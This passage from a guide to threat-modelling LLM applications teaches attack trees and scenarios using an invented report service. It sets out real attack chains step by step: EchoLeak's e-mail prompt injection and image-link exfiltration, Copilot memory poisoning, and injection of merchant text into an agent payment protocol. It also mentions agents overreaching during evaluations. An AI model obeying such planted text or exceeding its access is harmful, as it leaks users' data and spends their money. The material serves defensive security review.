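The question about the next component's assumptions usually takes the most work to answer, because developers rarely write those assumptions down. They may have assumed that the component's input is in a certain format, that it came from a colleague or that somebody has already checked it. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, gives the example of an application that uses a model to produce comma-separated tables. An attacker who gets the model to add an extra comma can corrupt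 whatever program reads the table next without breaking into it, because that program relies on the model to keep to the format.

The reviewer should say what the control is and where it runs. Instructions telling the model not to do something are a weak control. nccdavid argues that developers can't rely on models to moderate themselves, and that "soft" controls, such as a second model that monitors the first, are worth having as an extra layer but can't be the main defence. A permission check in ordinary code is a stronger control, provided it checks the right thing.

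The analyst asks separately what would reveal each step of the attack, because a control can fail without anyone noticing. A log counts as detection only if it records something that distinguishes the step from normal use and somebody reads it.

Attack scenarios branch more often with language models than with ordinary software. A permission check normally gives the same answer every time, but a model may ignore hostile text in one trial and follow it in the next. nccdavid notes that this inconsistency makes it harder both to defend a system with soft controls and to confirm that an attack has worked. So even if the model behaves well in one trial, the reviewer still has to work through what would happen if the control failed.

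A branch can end at a control only if someone has tested that control against the step it is meant to block. The design document may list the filter without specifying whether it reads the text inside PDFs. Shostack (2014), in a chapter on building attack trees, advises marking a prevented attack, for instance with the test case number, and leaving it on the page. Later readers can then see that the reviewer considered the attack, and can repeat the test if the system changes.

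### Forwards from an entry point, backwards from a harm

The procedure above works forwards, from the attacker's position to what the attacker could do from there. This is a good way to find harms that nobody had listed, because the reviewer follows the attacker's text wherever it goes. It can also waste a lot of time. One attachment may feed a model, a log, a status message and a store, each of which feeds something else, and most of these routes are harmless.

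A reviewer working backwards starts from the harm and asks what must be true immediately before it, then what must be true before that. This keeps attention on outcomes that matter and uncovers attack routes that don't involve the feature everyone is worried about. Schneier shows this with PGP, an e-mail encryption program whose users tended to worry about the length of the encryption key. He starts from the goal of reading an encrypted message and finds many easier ways than breaking the encryption, such as recording the victim's keystrokes or capturing the screen while the message is open, which a longer key would not prevent.

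A reviewer who works backwards can end up with a condition that sounds plausible but that no attacker could bring about. For example, the reviewer might reasonably write "someone has changed the prompt", but only a forward walk from some entry point can show whether anyone outside the company can change it.

It often helps to walk part of the way forward and part of the way backward, and see whether the two walks meet. On the report service, a forward walk from the attachment goes through P1, which reads PDFs, to what Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues call "attachment metadata". A backward walk from a customer's report goes through P3, which writes it, then through the pre-processed records and P4, which prepares them, to "customer records". If the metadata ends up in the customer records, the two walks join into a path from one customer's PDF to a report. The reviewer can now ask the developers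 whether it does.

### When to draw a tree

A scenario with a single route needs only a numbered list. An attack tree becomes useful when there are several ways to reach the same harm and the reviewer wants to know whether a control closes all of them or just one. For instance, the goal of getting a false claim into a customer's report might have this tree, in which any one of the four routes is enough:

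- The claim is in the records that P3 reads. This route needs both of the following, in this order:
  - someone gets the claim into a stored record
  - P4 includes that record in the material for this customer's report
- Someone adds the claim to P3's instructions.
- Someone edits the report or the dashboard after P3 has finished.
- The model learned the claim in training and repeats it.

Three of the four routes don't involve an attachment, so even a perfect attachment filter would leave them open. A reviewer who worked forwards only from the attachment would have missed them.

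Opinions vary on how hard attack trees are to make. Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute compared twelve methods in *Threat Modeling* (2018). They call attack trees easy to understand and adopt, but useful only when people already understand the system and its security concerns well. Shostack says the trees are very hard to create, despite their surface appeal. Most people can read a finished tree, but filling in the branches takes someone who knows the attacks.

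Shostack recommends putting an attacker's goal or a high-impact action at the root of the attack tree, then asking of each node whether there is another way it could happen. STRIDE can help answer that question. He also warns that there is no way to tell how many nodes a branch should have. His example is a tree for a safe that omits pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and hitting it with a hammer. To find missing nodes, Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to add to and repeating this, possibly over several months. Few teams reviewing a report service have that long, but most can ask a colleague to spend an hour adding to the tree.

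Drawing the tree as a group may be a mistake. Shostack describes a team that built six large trees of threats to American elections. The team collected a very large set of issues from the literature, brainstorming and their own research, then tried and failed to arrange them into a tree in a facilitated group session. Individuals eventually arranged them instead.

A tree can also hide the order of an attack's steps, because an AND node doesn't record it. In an outline that Shostack models on the election trees, the attacker must gather knowledge, then gain insider access, then attack the voting machines, but the outline doesn't show that the order matters. With language models, an attack may work only in a certain order, because text must be in a store before a later process can read it. The reviewer can use a tree to find the routes, then write out each serious one as an ordered scenario.

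Analysts can build a tree from an existing threat analysis. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) builds attack–defence trees, which show countermeasures as well as attacks, for a healthcare assistant that uses a language model. The trees start from an earlier STRIDE analysis of each element of the assistant. The researchers had assigned the threats from that analysis to eight security boundaries. Language models can now also draft trees, as in the system that *ThreatForest* (2026) describes.

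### Where scenarios come from

Incident reports are useful because they describe attacks that somebody has already carried out. Each case study in MITRE's ATLAS describes an attack as a sequence of techniques. To adapt one, the reviewer keeps what the attacker gained at each stage and replaces the components with those of his own system. If the original attacker got text into a shared document that a model later read, the reviewer looks for anything in the report service that outsiders can write to and a model later reads. If there is no such place, he can drop the case and note why.

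Collections of incidents leave out many threats. Foundjem and colleagues assembled 93 distinct threats to machine learning systems, of which 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports about harm from AI) and 55 from academic literature. They report several that ATLAS did not yet cover, including attacks that steal a commercial model by querying it. But an attack that worked in a paper may need access that no customer has. The original account of any case is also worth reading, because the researchers used a language model to extract much of the information from articles, and their paper wrongly lists GPT-2, an early language model, as a convolutional neural network.

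nccdavid offers four ready-made outlines, each with a stated goal: use the model to reach protected data, change what it tells other users, poison its training data, or get at secrets and other resources the model can use. A reviewer can try each on his own system in a few minutes. The training-data outline gives the report service's developers little to work on, because the company uses an outside provider's models. The outline about other users fits very well.

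A reviewer finds misuse cases by taking a feature from the system's list and asking who could use it to cause harm. Shostack (2014), in *Attacker Lists*, observes that attackers are unlikely to use features as their designers intended, unless a feature gives them administrator access. That rule is weaker for agents. The mail assistant, which may act on anyone's written request, comes fairly close to having such a feature.

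A team can also invent attackers. In a technique called Persona non Grata, the team describes an unwelcome user's motives and abilities, then works out that user's likely targets and methods. Carnegie Mellon University's *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (2018) traces the technique to DePaul University. According to *Identifying Implicit Vulnerabilities through Personas as Goal Models* (2020), researchers have used the text of such descriptions to find gaps between the designer's picture of a system and the attacker's. For the report service, one unwelcome user might be a salesman at a customer firm who wants the market to think well of his product. Another might be someone who has left a customer firm but whose e-mail address the service still accepts.

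Shostack publishes several sets of attackers but warns that many projects have failed when they tried to create such sets. Teams start arguing over what an attacker can do, for example whether their imaginary terrorist has access to a government laboratory. He presents the lists partly so that teams can try the approach and, if it fails, find out sooner. One set, which Microsoft staff wrote between 1999 and 2003 from FBI data on attacks, includes a computer technician who launched persistent denial-of-service attacks on her local library to contest a 25-cent fine. She depends on tools other people have published, which is the important detail for a scenario.

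If nobody can think of an attacker, the Security Cards, a deck of 42, may help. Shevchenko and colleagues describe the deck as a brainstorming aid. Its cards cover human impact and the adversary's motivations, resources and methods. Two of the method cards, "indirect attack" and "multi-phase attack", suit a system whose models take each other's output as input.

The team's own fears are an easy source of scenarios, and often a good one. The people who built the report service know which part they finished in a hurry, and the people who answer customers' complaints know which errors customers fail to notice. People usually describe a harm they fear ("what if we send someone the wrong figures?") without saying how it could happen, so the reviewer works backwards from the harm. Incident reports tend to describe the steps that led to a harm, but that harm may not matter in this system, so it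 is easier to start with the first step and work forwards.

### When no outsider attacks

An agent can cause harm without anyone attacking it. Suppose the company lets P3 choose which records to fetch, and an employee asks it for a report on a customer with little history. P3 fills the gap with figures from a similar customer's records. No permission check fails, because the service account has access to those records, but the company never meant P3 to use them for this report.

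Threat lists that focus on what happens to data can miss such a case. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a threat modelling method for mainly cloud-based organisations, criticises STRIDE because its categories don't cover who the actor is or whether anyone authorised the action. The idea of an actor who means no harm is older than AI agents, though. The attacker lists that Shostack collected include an OWASP category for accidents and carelessness, and Intel's "reckless employee" and "untrained employee".

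The procedure needs few changes when the agent takes the attacker's place. Its tools and permissions determine what it can already do, and the entry point is an ordinary task from someone entitled to give it. The first step is usually an obstacle, such as missing data or a tool that returns an error, and the reviewer asks what else the agent could do to finish the task. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during evaluations.

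To decide which control should stop the step, the reviewer needs a written statement of what the agent may do, such as "P3 may read only the records of the customer named in the request". Otherwise, nobody can say whether P3 went too far. The problem may not be visible in the usual log, which shows an approved account reading a table that it reads every day. To spot it, someone would need a log that records which report each record was read for.

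The reviewer doesn't have to settle why the agent would do this, because a misread instruction and a deliberate attempt to get round a limit lead to the same step, and the same control should stop both. nccdavid recommends treating language models themselves as potential threat actors and denying them anything one would not give to such an actor. This is a good starting point for deciding which customer records P3 should get, though taken literally it would stop P3 from writing reports, since it needs some customer's records to do so.

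### A five-step scenario for the report service

The following scenario is invented, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues report no such attack. Customer A makes industrial pumps. It has a registered address, can send PDFs and reads its own reports, but it has no login to the company's platform and doesn't know the prompts. Customer B buys pumps. The harm is that B receives a report containing A's false claim that a rival's pumps are unreliable.

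The scenario depends on four assumptions about the system:

- When P1 describes an attachment, the description contains some free text, such as a short summary.
- The service saves that description among the records that P4 later reads. The published list of flows names what leaves P1 and what enters P4, but doesn't connect the two.
- P4 draws on more than one customer's records when it prepares the market background for a report.
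- No employee checks the report against its sources before B gets it.

If any of these is false, this version of the attack fails. The table shows how the record for each step might look after the reviewer's first afternoon, when almost nothing has been verified.

| Step | Precondition | Action | Gain | Assumption | Control that should stop it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A has a registered address | A e-mails a PDF that includes the false claim | The claim is inside the service | The service accepts PDFs on any subject | E-mail validation | Validation looks for duplicates. Ask whether it looks at content |
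| 2 | P1 can read the text of the PDF | P1 repeats the claim in its description of the attachment | The claim is now in the service's own words | The description contains free text | A description limited to fixed fields, such as file name and date | None. Look at some real descriptions |
| 3 | The description contains the claim | The workflow saves the description | The claim stays after the task ends | P4 reads from this store, which doesn't mark text as coming from a customer | A label on every saved field showing its source | None. Look at the columns of the table |
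| 4 | The claim is in a store that P4 reads | P4 puts the claim into the records it prepares for B | The claim is among B's trusted internal data | P4 combines customers in the same market | A query that returns only B's records | None. Read the query |
| 5 | The claim is in the records that P3 receives | P3 writes the claim into B's report, and the service delivers it | B reads the claim as the company's own finding | Nobody checks reports before delivery | An analyst's check against the sources | None. Ask who reads the reports |

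The authorisation data entering P3 probably wouldn't stop the attack, because an authorisation check tests whether B is allowed to receive the report, and B is. The check doesn't cover the origin of each sentence, and by step 5 nothing in the records would show it.

The scenario branches at step 1, because the PDF could contain either an instruction aimed at the model or a false statement about pumps. Suppose the company has a filter that reliably catches instructions hidden in attachments. The filter would stop the instruction but not the false statement, because a claim that a certain pump often breaks down is normal in a document about pumps. The reviewer should therefore record the filter as a control for the instruction branch only, and look for another way to stop the false statement.

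Plain falsehoods have worked outside the laboratory. nccdavid cites a prank in which World of Warcraft players filled an online forum with excitement about an invented character called Glorbo, and an automated news site published an article about it. nccdavid calls the wider pattern *persistent world corruption*, in which a model serving one user reads material that another user can write. For example, when a model summarises a forum thread, anyone who posts in the thread can influence the summary that everyone else sees. The report service is worse in one respect, because B thinks it is reading the company's own analysis, whereas people who read a forum summary know that strangers wrote the posts.

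A second branch starts at step 4. If the query returns only B's records, A's claim doesn't reach B's report by this route. But the claim is still in the store, and the reviewer should ask who else reads it. An employee preparing for a sales call might open A's history and mistake the claim for a colleague's research. That would be a new scenario with the same first three steps.

A complaint from B, perhaps months later, would most likely reveal the attack. If the store keeps no source for each field, the company couldn't trace the claim to A's PDF. The label in the row for step 3 would therefore help with discovery and investigation even if nobody used it to block anything. This record doesn't yet contain the test results needed to explain fully which controls should stop which step.

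### Keeping the record

Preconditions and assumptions are easy to confuse. A precondition is what a step needs to happen, while an assumption is something about the system that the reviewer accepts without checking. For example, the precondition of step 4 is that the claim is in a store that P4 reads. This depends partly on the assumption, made at step 3, that P4 reads from that store.

Each precondition should come from an earlier gain, the attacker's starting position or the way the system works. The reviewer can check this by reading down the columns. If a precondition has no source, the scenario has a gap, usually because the writer knew the ending and skipped a step to get there. In the table, P1's ability to read PDFs comes from the system's design, which the list of processes confirms. P4's use of several customers' records would also come from the design, but nobody has confirmed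 it yet.

Under evidence, the reviewer should distinguish direct observations from claims. "The query is limited to one customer, read on 3 March" deserves more trust than "the developer thinks the query is limited to one customer." The entry needs a date and a version because the provider may replace the model and the company may rewrite a prompt. Schneier similarly notes that the values in an attack tree change as attacks become easier and as the analyst gets better information.

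The reviewer should also note in the control column when there is no control. An empty cell might mean that the reviewer found none or forgot to look, and after six months nobody is likely to remember which.

### Scenarios too vague to test

Many reviews contain a sentence such as "A malicious actor uses prompt injection to compromise the AI and steal customer data." The danger is real, but a tester wouldn't know where to begin, because the sentence omits whether the actor is a customer or a stranger, which input they use, which of the four model processes they target and how the data gets back to them. Whatever the tester tried, someone could later object that the sentence meant a different attack.

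A usable version might read, "A registered customer, who can send PDFs but can't log in, gets a report on himself that contains another customer's sales figures." The tester now knows what account to set up, what to send and where to look. The tester can also rule out the scenario as written by showing that P3 can't obtain another customer's figures under any request.

A scenario can also be too specific. If it depends on exact wording in the PDF, the company can block that wording and declare the problem solved, even though slightly different text still gets through. The scenario should state what the text has to achieve at each step and leave the wording to whoever runs the test.

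To check that a scenario is specific enough, the reviewer can give it to a colleague who didn't help write it and ask what he would do first and what result would make him stop. If he can't answer, the missing details are usually the attacker's starting position or the harm. A vague scenario may still be worth keeping as a note of something that worries the team. The reviewer can write down the worst outcome it suggests as the harm and work backwards from there.

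## Attack paths that appear only when steps are joined

A reviewer with a checklist could reasonably pass every component in the pump maker's attack, because each one does the job it was built for. Two correct answers may even depend on each other. Suppose each customer gets a status message listing the record numbers of all the reports in that day's batch, and a download page opens any report when someone enters its number. One reviewer passes the messages because a number by itself reveals nothing, and a colleague passes the download page because no outsider could guess a number. Both considered disclosure and wrote down a sensible reason, but any customer can read everyone's reports by entering the numbers from the message.

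A chain is an attack path in which an earlier step creates a condition that a later step needs. *AGATE* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents while they run, notes that each operation in an attack can be legitimate. Whether the combination crosses a protected boundary depends on the order of the operations, their arguments and who authorised them. A checklist may cover every operation without covering their order.

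### Four ways for one step to help another

In the record-number example, one step gives the attacker information needed for the next. Reviewers easily underrate such leaks because they judge information by what it reveals rather than by what an attacker can do with it.

A step can also disable the control that would stop the next one. If an analyst checks every report before delivery, switching off that check does not itself harm any customer, so a reviewer who considers that step alone will find no damage. The reviewer has to rate it by the later steps that the analyst would have caught.

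Untrusted data can gain trust by passing through a trusted component. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) gives the example of a research agent that searches the web and a trading agent that acts on its reports. The designers might separate the two so that the agent exposed to the web can't trade. But if a web page can get the research agent to put hostile text in a report, and that text can get the trading agent to buy, whoever wrote the page controls the purchase. Checking who sent the report wouldn't help, because the research agent did send it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of multi-agent systems, finds the same pattern in earlier attacks, where outside content passes through trusted agents until it reaches one that can write code or send mail.

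A stored change can take effect later. The security company Varonis found that a web page could plant instructions in the memory of Microsoft's Copilot assistant when a user asked it to summarize the page. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the instructions survived even a password change. A tester who watches only the session with the summary may see nothing wrong.

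*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that the stored change and whatever later triggers it are separate and may come from different people. If an e-mail was the trigger, deleting it leaves the planted text in memory. Similarly, replacing the model leaves a malicious add-on in place.

Matsuoka also warns against treating evidence that each step works as evidence that the whole attack works. In his main scenario, dormant instructions sit in software that many organisations use until a later message triggers mass deletion of files and backups. Researchers have demonstrated the individual steps, but up to 5 August 2026 he found no public record of anyone carrying out the whole attack. A reviewer cannot estimate its chance of success by multiplying the published success rates for the steps, because those rates come from different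 systems.

### A payment protocol and its 48 threats

A recent analysis of Google's Agent Payments Protocol demonstrates two attack chains in enough detail to examine each step. The protocol lets a shopping agent buy things for a user. The user gives approval by signing a mandate, a record that others can check for tampering. If she is present, she approves one finalized purchase. If she will be away, she approves limits, such as a maximum price, and the agent later signs a mandate for a particular purchase within them. In both cases, she approves on a separate screen that shows what she is signing. A *credential provider* then checks the payment mandate and issues the credential that allows the payment.

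The signature protects the mandate's terms once they exist, but not the material the agent used to work them out, such as catalogue text, tool results and messages from the merchant's agent.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used MAESTRO to look for threats in version 0.2 of the protocol, which Google released in April 2026. They considered five architectures, ranging from one shopping agent that deals with one merchant agent to a design in which both sides use the same tool server. For each threat, they recorded who attacks, where, with what capability, in which architecture and for what goal. They then sorted the 48 threats by what each one corrupts first:

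| Family | What the attack corrupts | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | The material from which an agent writes a mandate | 10 | A merchant's catalogue text changes the terms |
| Authority spoofing | The link between an action and whoever had the right to take it | 9 | A component accepts a call from the wrong role |
| Supply chain and trust roots | Software, prompts and identities that the system relies on | 13 | A new release loosens an agent's instructions |
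| State binding | The match between what the user approved and what happens | 9 | Someone uses a mandate twice |
| Accountability | The records needed to settle a dispute | 7 | A marketplace hides which seller set the price |

The researchers scored each threat by averaging a standard severity rating with a rating for agent-related factors such as autonomy and memory. Eight threats scored high in at least one architecture, and the researchers built five demonstrations to cover them. Three demonstrations use one threat each, and the other two are chains that use the remaining five.

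### A name collision that makes role confusion useful

In the shorter chain, a camera shop and its largest competitor sell through the same payments platform. The shopping agents, the merchants' agents and the credential provider all reach their tools through one shared layer. The competitor runs a tool server on that layer, as merchants on the platform normally can.

The competitor gives one of its tools almost the same name as the standard tool for price quotes. The shopping agent looks up tool names across all the connected servers, so some of its requests go to the competitor. The competitor's quotes are correct, and nobody notices. But each request contains details of a purchase in progress, including its transaction identifier.

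The competitor then uses that identifier to call operations reserved for the credential provider. The provider checks the channel the call came through but not the caller's role. A merchant's channel is legitimate, so the provider answers.

Neither weakness is enough for this attack on its own. The name collision leaks information but gives the competitor no authority, and the role confusion is of little use without a live transaction. Every call carries the platform's signature, so the audit trail lists only the platform.

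### From $50 to $80

The longer chain starts when a user asks her shopping agent to buy a camera for no more than $50 while she is away. One of the agent's several sub-agents compares each proposed mandate with her request. It is instructed to object if the amount is too high or a restriction she asked for is missing.

A new release changes those instructions so that the sub-agent accepts a difference when the context seems to justify it. A malicious merchant then supplies that context in its catalogue, which states that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80 and that the payee will be decided at checkout. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee, and the shopping agent copies this into the proposed mandate. The sub-agent accepts the merchant's explanation and doesn't object.

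The approval screen shows the $80 limit and the missing payee restriction, but describes both as leeway for checkout costs. The user has had no warning, so she approves. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

This chain combines all four mechanisms. The changed instructions disable a control, and a trusted sub-agent accepts the merchant's text as a reason. The quote supplies the figures for the mandate, and the agent uses the mandate after the user has left.

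The attack is hard to carry out. The merchant must either influence a release of somebody else's shopping agent or happen to find one whose instructions have already changed. The user must also approve a limit $30 above the one she gave. Aviv and colleagues ran their demonstrations on their own testbed because no complete public deployment existed, and they report no success rates for the two chains.

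### Which link each fix removes

The researchers propose a fix for every link. The last column of the table is inferred from how the attacks work rather than from test results.

| Link | What it gives the attacker | Proposed fix | What remains if this is the only fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name collision | A live transaction identifier | Tie each tool name to one server for the whole session | The provider still answers the wrong role if the caller gets an identifier elsewhere |
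| Role confusion | Use of the credential provider's operations | Require a signature on every call that covers the caller, its role and the transaction | The competitor still sees details of other merchants' sales |
| Loosened instructions | A check that no longer objects | Tie prompts to approved releases, and enforce the rule in ordinary code | The merchant's text still shapes the proposal, but the check objects to it |
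| Merchant's catalogue text | A reason for wider limits | Keep the source attached to the text, and never let it justify wider limits | A bad quote or a mistake by the agent could still widen the mandate |
| Quote copied into the mandate | An $80 limit and no named payee | Fix the format of quotes, and have the approval screen reject limits above the user's | The earlier weaknesses remain, but the mandate can't exceed her limit |

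Removing any one link breaks the chain as described, but some fixes also block other routes to the same harm. The best example is the check on the approval screen. It compares the final mandate with the user's limit, so it can catch the extra $30 whether it came from a catalogue, a quote or the agent's own error. The screen has to get the $50 limit from a source the shopping agent can't change. If the agent supplies both the limit and the mandate, both may be wrong, and the check may not catch the error.

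### Too many combinations to read through

Checking every combination of listed threats for chains would take a long time. With 48 threats, there are 48 × 47 = 2,256 ordered pairs and 48 × 47 × 46 = 103,776 ordered triples. Checking the triples alone, at one minute each, would take about 43 working weeks of 40 hours.

Most of these combinations are impossible, and the architecture rules out many at once. For example, a deployment without tool servers can't have colliding tool names, and dropping that one threat removes 94 pairs and 6,486 triples.

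For each remaining threat, the reviewer can write down what it requires and what it gives the attacker. These entries match the precondition and gain columns in the pump maker's scenario, except that nobody has put the threats in order yet. The whole catalogue needs at most 96 short entries. The reviewer need only examine the pairs in which one threat provides something the other requires.

Knowing the attacker's goal narrows the search further. Suppose the goal is a payment that nobody authorised. Role confusion can lead to such a payment, but it needs a live transaction identifier, so the reviewer looks for anything that could leak one. The name collision can, and two other threats in the catalogue look as if they could too: a shared tool server whose cache leaks data between parties, and a platform that mixes up different merchants' records. A reviewer who had read only about the demonstrated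 chain might fix the tool names and miss these other two threats.

The goal also affects how serious a threat is. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* argues for judging impact by what the whole path achieves. A leaked identifier might deserve a low rating in a system where it gives an attacker no further access, and a much higher one where it leads to a payment.

Even a search of every pair and triple would miss attacks that include a step nobody has listed as a threat. The $80 purchase, for example, also requires the user to press "approve", which is a normal part of the protocol.

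### What the catalogue contributed

The payment example is weaker evidence against checklists than it may seem, because all five links in the two chains are in a catalogue that the researchers built with a framework. Someone without the catalogue might have thought of the $80 purchase, but the paper doesn't test this. It does show that scenarios can join listed threats into attacks, and the list made this easier. One line in the catalogue even describes a combination, in which several sub-agents each take a valid action but together go beyond what the user wanted.

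The paper also doesn't show how common such chains are. Its demonstrations were chosen to cover the eight threats with high scores, and it reports no search for chains among the other forty, where one would expect to find links that look minor in isolation. Its comparison with threats proposed by a language model and its scanner experiment also count threats one at a time.

### EchoLeak, and what a checklist would have caught

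An attack chain against a widely used product gives a better idea of what a careful checklist review could have achieved. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, showed that a stranger could steal information from it by sending one e-mail, an attack they called EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the problem before they published, and there is no evidence that anyone used the attack on a customer.

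Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives Aim's own account. The attack works like this:

1. The stranger sends an e-mail with instructions that seem to be meant for the employee. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection lets it through.
2. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieves the e-mail along with internal material. To make this more likely, the e-mail covers many common office topics.
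3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts the most sensitive information it has into a web address in its answer. A filter removes links to outside sites but misses one way of writing them.
4. The address is marked as an image, so the employee's browser requests it without a click.
5. The browser loads images only from approved domains. One of these belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request, and the service passes the information to the stranger's server.

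Every step of the attack fits under a heading on some existing list. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches the steps to five categories in OWASP's 2023 list for language models, to OWASP's list for web applications, and to NIST's security controls. But Reddy and Gujral worked from published accounts of the attack, so they already knew what to look for. A reviewer wouldn't have learned from a heading such as "insecure output handling" which kind of link to try.

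A reviewer whose checklist covered only whether controls existed would have found nothing wrong, because Copilot had an injection classifier, a link filter and a list of approved domains. A good checklist would also have covered whether each control was complete. The question "Does the filter catch every form of link that the screen can display?" would have exposed the gap in step 3, and "Can any approved domain be made to fetch an address that a stranger chooses?" would have led to the Teams service. A patient reviewer could have answered these ordinary web security questions without knowing much about language models.

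The gap in the link filter was the more useful of the two to find, because closing it would have stopped both the image and an earlier version of the attack that used a clickable link. Without the Teams service, the stranger could still have used that link, or a similar route through SharePoint that required the employee to accept an invitation.

Step 2 is the step a checklist would most likely have passed. Copilot could read only what the employee was allowed to read, so a question about permissions would have been ticked correctly, as with the mail assistant's calendar. Ravia compares the e-mail to a program with few rights that gets a more privileged program to open files for it. To see the danger, a reviewer has to follow the stranger's text into an input that also contains confidential files and then follow the answer out to the browser.

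Later attacks on Copilot suggest that Microsoft's fix left much of this structure in place. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain that joins a new kind of prompt injection to two classic web flaws. TechRadar reports that the three flaws could do little harm separately, so SearchLeak is a better example of underrated links than the payment chains. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the team behind EchoLeak has since found three more ways to use a hostile e-mail to get data out of Copilot. Microsoft has patched those too.

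SearchLeak and one of the three newer attacks send the data out through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which fetches an address that the attacker supplies. Bing was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025. A reviewer who had checked whether every domain on that list, not only Teams, would fetch such an address might have found this route before the attackers' next attempt.

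## What experiments show about checklists and scenarios

It is easy to say which question would have exposed an attack such as EchoLeak after it has happened. An experiment tests a method more fairly, because the participants don't know beforehand what is wrong with the system. Researchers have run several experiments in which people reviewed a design, a document or some code in a prescribed way. None of those described here used a system built around a language model, and nobody appears to have published a trial comparing checklists with attack scenarios on such a system.

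### Precision, recall and productivity

To score a review, researchers compare it with a reference list of the real threats to the system. A reported threat that is real is a true positive (TP), and one that is not real is a false positive (FP). A real threat that the reviewer overlooked is a false negative (FN). The usual measures are:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported threats that are real
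- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real threats that the reviewer found
- Productivity = TP / hours of work

Suppose the report service faces 60 real threats. A reviewer spends five hours on it and reports 20 threats, of which 15 are real. Her precision is 0.75, her recall is 0.25 and her productivity is three real threats an hour.

People who rely on a review usually care most about recall, because nobody builds a control against a threat they overlooked. Recall is also the hardest of these to measure, since the researchers have to know every real threat. Recall differs from element coverage, which is the share of components or listed threats that a review has considered. A reviewer who answers all 166 STRIDE questions about the report service has complete element coverage, even if most of her answers are wrong.

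### STRIDE in the classroom

The most detailed figures on STRIDE come from *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), a three-year study of 57 master's students in computer science. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing newspapers online, used by journalists, subscribers and advertisers. They had about 50 pages of documentation, a four-hour laboratory session and then about ten days to finish. Each team drew a data flow diagram and applied STRIDE to it, using a catalogue of 12 trees that break the six STRIDE categories into concrete threats.

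The average precision was 0.81 and the average recall 0.36, so most of the threats that teams reported were correct, but they missed nearly two thirds of those the researchers were looking for. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 counting the time spent writing them up. The students didn't find the method hard, and their questionnaire answers suggested that they had little idea how much they had missed.

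The best of the ten teams found 53 threats and missed 2, while the other nine found between 8 and 38 each and had an average recall of 0.29. The best team also had the smallest diagram, with seven elements. Across all ten teams, however, Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the number of correct threats and either the size of the diagram or the hours spent, so this team's success is weak evidence that reviewers should work on small pieces.

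The researchers looked for threats that teams regularly forgot and didn't find any. They had the impression that the number of possibilities overwhelmed the students, since the catalogue lists 16 kinds of information disclosure and 20 kinds of denial of service. Many of the wrong answers concerned repudiation, where teams often described a threat too vaguely for anyone to judge it.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams first added login and permission controls to the system and then analysed it. Precision was 0.76, recall 0.31 and productivity 0.5 threats an hour. Their diagrams were more than three times as large as those from the earlier years, and the teams took almost three times as long.

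A threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, and the researchers calculated recall by treating the applicable entries a team had not used as misses. The recall of 0.36 is therefore the share of applicable entries that people found with the catalogue available to them. A real threat missing from the catalogue would have counted as an error if a team reported it, and wouldn't have counted at all if every team missed it. An attack with several steps could score only through steps that matched an entry. The study gives good evidence that people use lists incompletely, but it can't show how much a list leaves out.

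The third-year teams also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, every team assumed that the system would have some form of authentication, although the task asked them to specify it. Afterwards, they required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. They also began to plan for permission checks failing, for instance by encrypting stored data. This is a substantial improvement, but there was no comparison group, so it may be partly due to the teams having a second attempt.

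### A replication with different numbers

STRIDE has a second variant, STRIDE per interaction, in which the reviewer considers each flow together with the elements at both ends. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, compared it with STRIDE per element. They divided 45 master's students into 22 teams, nearly all pairs, and had them analyse a remote home-monitoring system. Their study repeated an earlier comparison of the same variants with 110 students, so it doesn't directly check the newspaper study.

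| | Per element | Per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 12 | 10 |
| Average precision | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Average productivity (correct threats per hour) | 2.5 | 3.57 |

The differences were not statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two variants were equivalent, which they defined as a difference of no more than 0.05 in precision and 0.5 threats an hour in productivity, but couldn't show that they were. They did not measure recall, the only measure on which the earlier experiment had found a significant difference.

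This result leaves the question open because the experiment was small and the teams' scores varied a lot. As a rule of thumb, an experiment with two groups of n teams each has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 4σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of scores within a group. Here σ was about 0.27 and n was about 11, so only a difference in precision of about 0.33 or more would be detected that reliably. One variant could be much more precise than the other without this experiment showing it.

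The precision of 0.40 is also half of what the Belgian students achieved with much the same technique. The conditions explain at least some of this difference. The pairs worked for about two hours on average, while the larger teams put in about 25 hours between them. The marking also differed. Mbaka and Tuma counted an entry as false if it lacked a description or a stated assumption, and only 7 of the 70 threats one pair submitted counted as correct. A precision figure for STRIDE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the working conditions and how the threats were marked.

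### Attack trees, misuse cases and invented attackers

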